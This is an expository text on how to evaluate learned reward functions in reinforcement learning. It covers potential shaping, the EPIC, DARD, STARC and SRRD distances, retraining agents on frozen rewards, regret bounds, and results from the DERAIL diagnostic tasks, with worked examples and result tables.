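Potential shaping is harder to spot. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the added terms cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

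No policy can influence the starting state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ cannot change the ranking of policies. The other term, $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$, has little effect in a long episode. At $\gamma$ = 0.99 and $T$ = 1,000, it is about 0.00004 times the potential of the last state.

Shaping can also distort the results of the two tests above. Suppose a 50-step clip of steady walking earns a total reward of 40, another of a walker getting up from the floor earns 20, and the teacher prefers the walking. If we shape the reward with a potential that is 0 on the floor and 30 when upright, with γ = 0.99, the totals become 25 for walking and about 42 for getting up. The shaped reward now contradicts the teacher's label but still has the same best policy, so low accuracy doesn't prove that a reward is bad.

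Gleave and colleagues note that correlations between whole-episode returns have a similar weakness if the starting state varies. Potential shaping doesn't affect what an agent should do, but it can change these correlations. Suppose two unrelated rewards have returns that each have a standard deviation of 10. If both are shaped so that episodes from one half of the starting states gain 100 and the rest lose 100, the correlation between the returns rises from 0 to 0.99. If the two rewards are shaped with opposite potentials, the correlation is −0.99.

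### EPIC on a two-state example

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, removes potential shaping before it compares two rewards. It first converts each reward $R$ to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently at random, and $A$ is a random action. The distance between two rewards is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between their standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

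Consider an agent that can be in state A or state B, and at each step either stays or moves. The true reward is 1 for arriving in B (or staying there) and 0 otherwise. Let γ be 0.9, and give all four transitions equal weight. Three learned rewards are to be compared with the true one:

- The shaped reward adds a potential of 0 in A and 10 in B.
- The opposite reward pays for arriving in A.
- The shuttle reward pays only for moving from A to B, so an agent does best by going back and forth.

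Under the shaped reward, the average reward for leaving a state is (0 + 10)/2 = 5 for A and (−10 + 0)/2 = −5 for B, so the overall average is 0. The transition from A to B has a reward of 10. To standardise it, we add 0.9 times B's average, then subtract A's average and 0.9 times the overall average, which gives 10 − 4.5 − 5 − 0 = 0.5. The true reward for the same transition is 1 and all its averages are 0.5, so its standard form is also 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.5.

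The table lists the four transitions in the order A to A, A to B, B to A, and B to B. The plain difference is the root mean square difference from the true reward.

| Reward | Original values | Plain difference | Standard form | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Shaped | 0, 10, −10, 0 | 6.7 | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Shuttle | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | −0.275, 0.275, 0.225, −0.225 | 0.67 |
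| Opposite | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1 |

The shaped reward is by far the worst of the three when measured by plain difference, but it is the only one that trains the right behaviour.

### What the later distances repair

EPIC's averages include jumps between states that no agent could make in one step, such as from lying on the floor to mid-stride. A learned reward network is never trained on such jumps, so its output there is arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem with a reward that is correct on every possible transition and random on the impossible ones. In a navigation task with bouncing balls, this reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was about 0.64, yet agents trained on it did at least as well as those trained on the true reward.

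Their own distance, DARD, draws the next states from a model of the environment, so that nearly all the transitions are ones the agent could make. The noisy reward then has a distance of 0. On Reacher, they compared a reward learned from simulated preferences with one fitted directly to reward values:

| Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return of a trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82 |
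| Learned from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 33 |

EPIC rates the preference-based reward as slightly closer to the true reward, although an agent trained on it performs much worse. DARD ranks the rewards correctly, but the gap of 0.014 gives little indication of how much the returns differ.

DARD needs an accurate model of the environment. Wulfe and colleagues also found it unreliable where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because the comparison then mostly measures noise in the network. Their example is robots with short time steps and smooth rewards, which probably describes many walking and robot-arm tasks.

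STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that also removes differences with no effect on expected reward. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, paying 0 for one and 2 for the other is equivalent to paying 1 for both. EPIC and DARD treat these as different rewards. One STARC standardisation uses the value function $V^\pi$, the expected discounted return from each state under some fixed policy, such as random actions:

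$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

The average includes only the next states that the action can produce. In the two-state example, EPIC, DARD and this version of STARC all give the same standard forms, because every transition is possible and random actions lead to both states equally often.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. They measured how well each distance between rewards correlated with regret, the return lost by optimising one reward instead of the other. The correlation was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for STARC.

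On Reacher, the STARC distance was harder to estimate. A shaped copy of the true reward should have a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. The order is right, so the estimates can rank candidates, but a researcher with a single learned reward could not tell from an estimate of 0.90 whether the reward was perfect or badly flawed.

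Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that STARC's value functions require repeated computation, which comparing rewards directly was supposed to avoid. They are more concerned that EPIC's averages become unreliable when the sample lacks most of the transitions needed to compute them. On a 10 × 10 grid, for example, there are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. To compensate, the distance they propose, SRRD, adds further averages to the standardisation. This could matter for offline datasets, where researchers cannot go back and collect the missing transitions.

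### Training a new agent on the frozen reward

Another test, which takes more compute, is to freeze the learned reward and train a new agent on it from scratch. Online methods train the reward and the agent together, so the final reward may be accurate only for behaviour close to the final agent's. A new agent performs poorly at first, so it needs a reward that is also accurate for poor behaviour.

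Gleave and colleagues ran this test on a maze where a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They included AIRL, an adversarial method that learns a reward from demonstrations while it trains an agent. They then repeated the test with the wall in a different place. The table gives true returns (closer to zero is better) and EPIC distances for a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Agent trained alongside | New agent, same maze | New agent, moved wall |
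|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.00 | | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.03 | | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.06 | | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The agents that AIRL trained while learning its rewards did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but those rewards, once frozen, were nearly useless for training a new agent. A benchmark that scored only the original agents would not have detected this failure.

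The reward learned from simulated preferences passed both tests. After the wall was moved, an agent that repeated its old route would run into it, but an agent trained from scratch on the same reward found its way. The best reason to want a correct reward, rather than just a good policy, is that it can be reused when the environment changes. A user who needs only one trained walker may not care if the reward fails with another agent.

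Because the test involves training, it is again hard to tell whether a poor result comes from a bad reward or from bad training. The test therefore needs a reference agent trained from scratch on the true reward with the same algorithm.

### Whether a small error guarantees a good policy

All of these measures rest on the assumption that a reward close to the true one will train a good policy. Gleave and colleagues prove a version of this for environments with finitely many states and actions. If $\pi_A$ is the best policy for the true reward $R_A$ and $\pi_B$ is the best for the learned reward $R_B$, the true return lost by using $\pi_B$ is at most

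$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

$\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward. $K$ is large if either policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution.

The guarantee is very loose. In the two-state example, $K$ is 4, and an agent that starts in A can earn a discounted return of 10. With the shuttle reward it earns 5.3, a loss of 4.7, while the formula allows a loss of more than 300. The formula would rule out losing all 10 only for EPIC distances below about 0.02.

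A learned reward with a small average error can also be wrong enough in a single state to ruin the agent's behavior. Suppose the learned reward is exact in 9,999 states out of 10,000, all of which pay at most 1, and pays 10 in the remaining state. Its average error is about 0.001. An agent trained on this reward will go to that state and stay there if it can, whatever the state's true reward. Random test data would rarely include the state, but training the agent amounts to a search for such states.

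Gleave and colleagues built such a reward, called Mirage, for their maze. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 with data from random behaviour and 0.00005 with data from an expert, because neither kind of behaviour often reaches that spot. Agents trained on Mirage had a mean return of −30.4, as bad as AIRL's. With a mixture of random and expert behaviour, the distance was 0.40, large enough to signal a problem. But the designers knew where the flaw was, and a researcher who doesn't can't be sure that any mixture covers it.

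Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances give both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss, measured as a share of the range between the best and worst possible returns. EPIC has no such lower bound, so the EPIC distance between two rewards can be large even when they rank every policy identically. Skalse and colleagues argue that we should not expect to improve on STARC substantially. That seems too strong, because their bounds contain constants that can make two STARC distances behave quite differently in practice, and their proofs cover only finite environments, while the walker's states are continuous.

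An inaccurate reward can still train a good policy. Offline agents, for example, have learned good policies from a reward of zero everywhere. Even a perfect direct test of the reward therefore measures something different from the policy's score, so researchers have reason to report both.

### DERAIL's diagnostic tasks

A preference-based walker can fail for so many reasons that it is usually impossible to identify the cause. *DERAIL*, the suite whose early-ending tasks exposed the constant-offset problem, uses tasks so small that each tests mainly one thing. It scores the policy, but an ordinary agent trained on the true reward comes close to the best score in most runs, so a low score suggests a problem in the reward learning. The table summarises Freire and colleagues' results for Christiano and colleagues' method on the other eight tasks.

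| Task | Difficulty it isolates | Result for preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | a shortcut that ends in disaster half the time | avoids the flaw |
| NoisyObs | two useful measurements among 20 random ones | varies widely between runs |
| Branching | ten correct choices in a row | often fails to learn the path |
| Parabola | continuous actions | does well |
| LargestSum | an input of 50 numbers | poor if the reward network ignores the action |
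| InitShift | a starting point that the expert never visits | succeeds |
| ProcGoal | a grid too large to explore fully | reasonable, but varies between runs |
| Sort | sorting a list by swapping elements | better than most methods if the reward network ignores the action |

Preference learning was the only method for learning from people that succeeded on InitShift. The others learn from an expert's demonstrations, which don't cover the part of the task where the learner starts. With preference learning, a teacher can compare clips from that part.

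Demonstrations are a great advantage on Branching because they show the path. A preference-based agent has to find the path by trial and error, and every comparison is a tie until it does. A random agent makes ten correct two-way choices in a row only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

Freire and colleagues suspect that the queries aren't varied enough. Suppose the agent first reaches an excellent state halfway through training. The reward network has no labels for that state, so its output there is arbitrary and probably lower than for familiar, fairly good states. Training then steers the agent away from the state, and the teacher never judges the clips that would correct the reward.

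They tried three remedies. Training the policy more slowly helped a little on Branching. A bonus for visiting states that rarely appear in queries helped more there and on LargestSum, but lowered the scores on Parabola and ProcGoal, perhaps because the agent explored too much. The simplest remedy, having the agent take a random action 10% of the time while the program collected clips for the teacher, worked best and matched or beat the original method on every task. These changes may not help a walker or a robot arm, where that many random actions might knock the robot over, but a research group can test such an idea on the small tasks before running it for days on the large ones.
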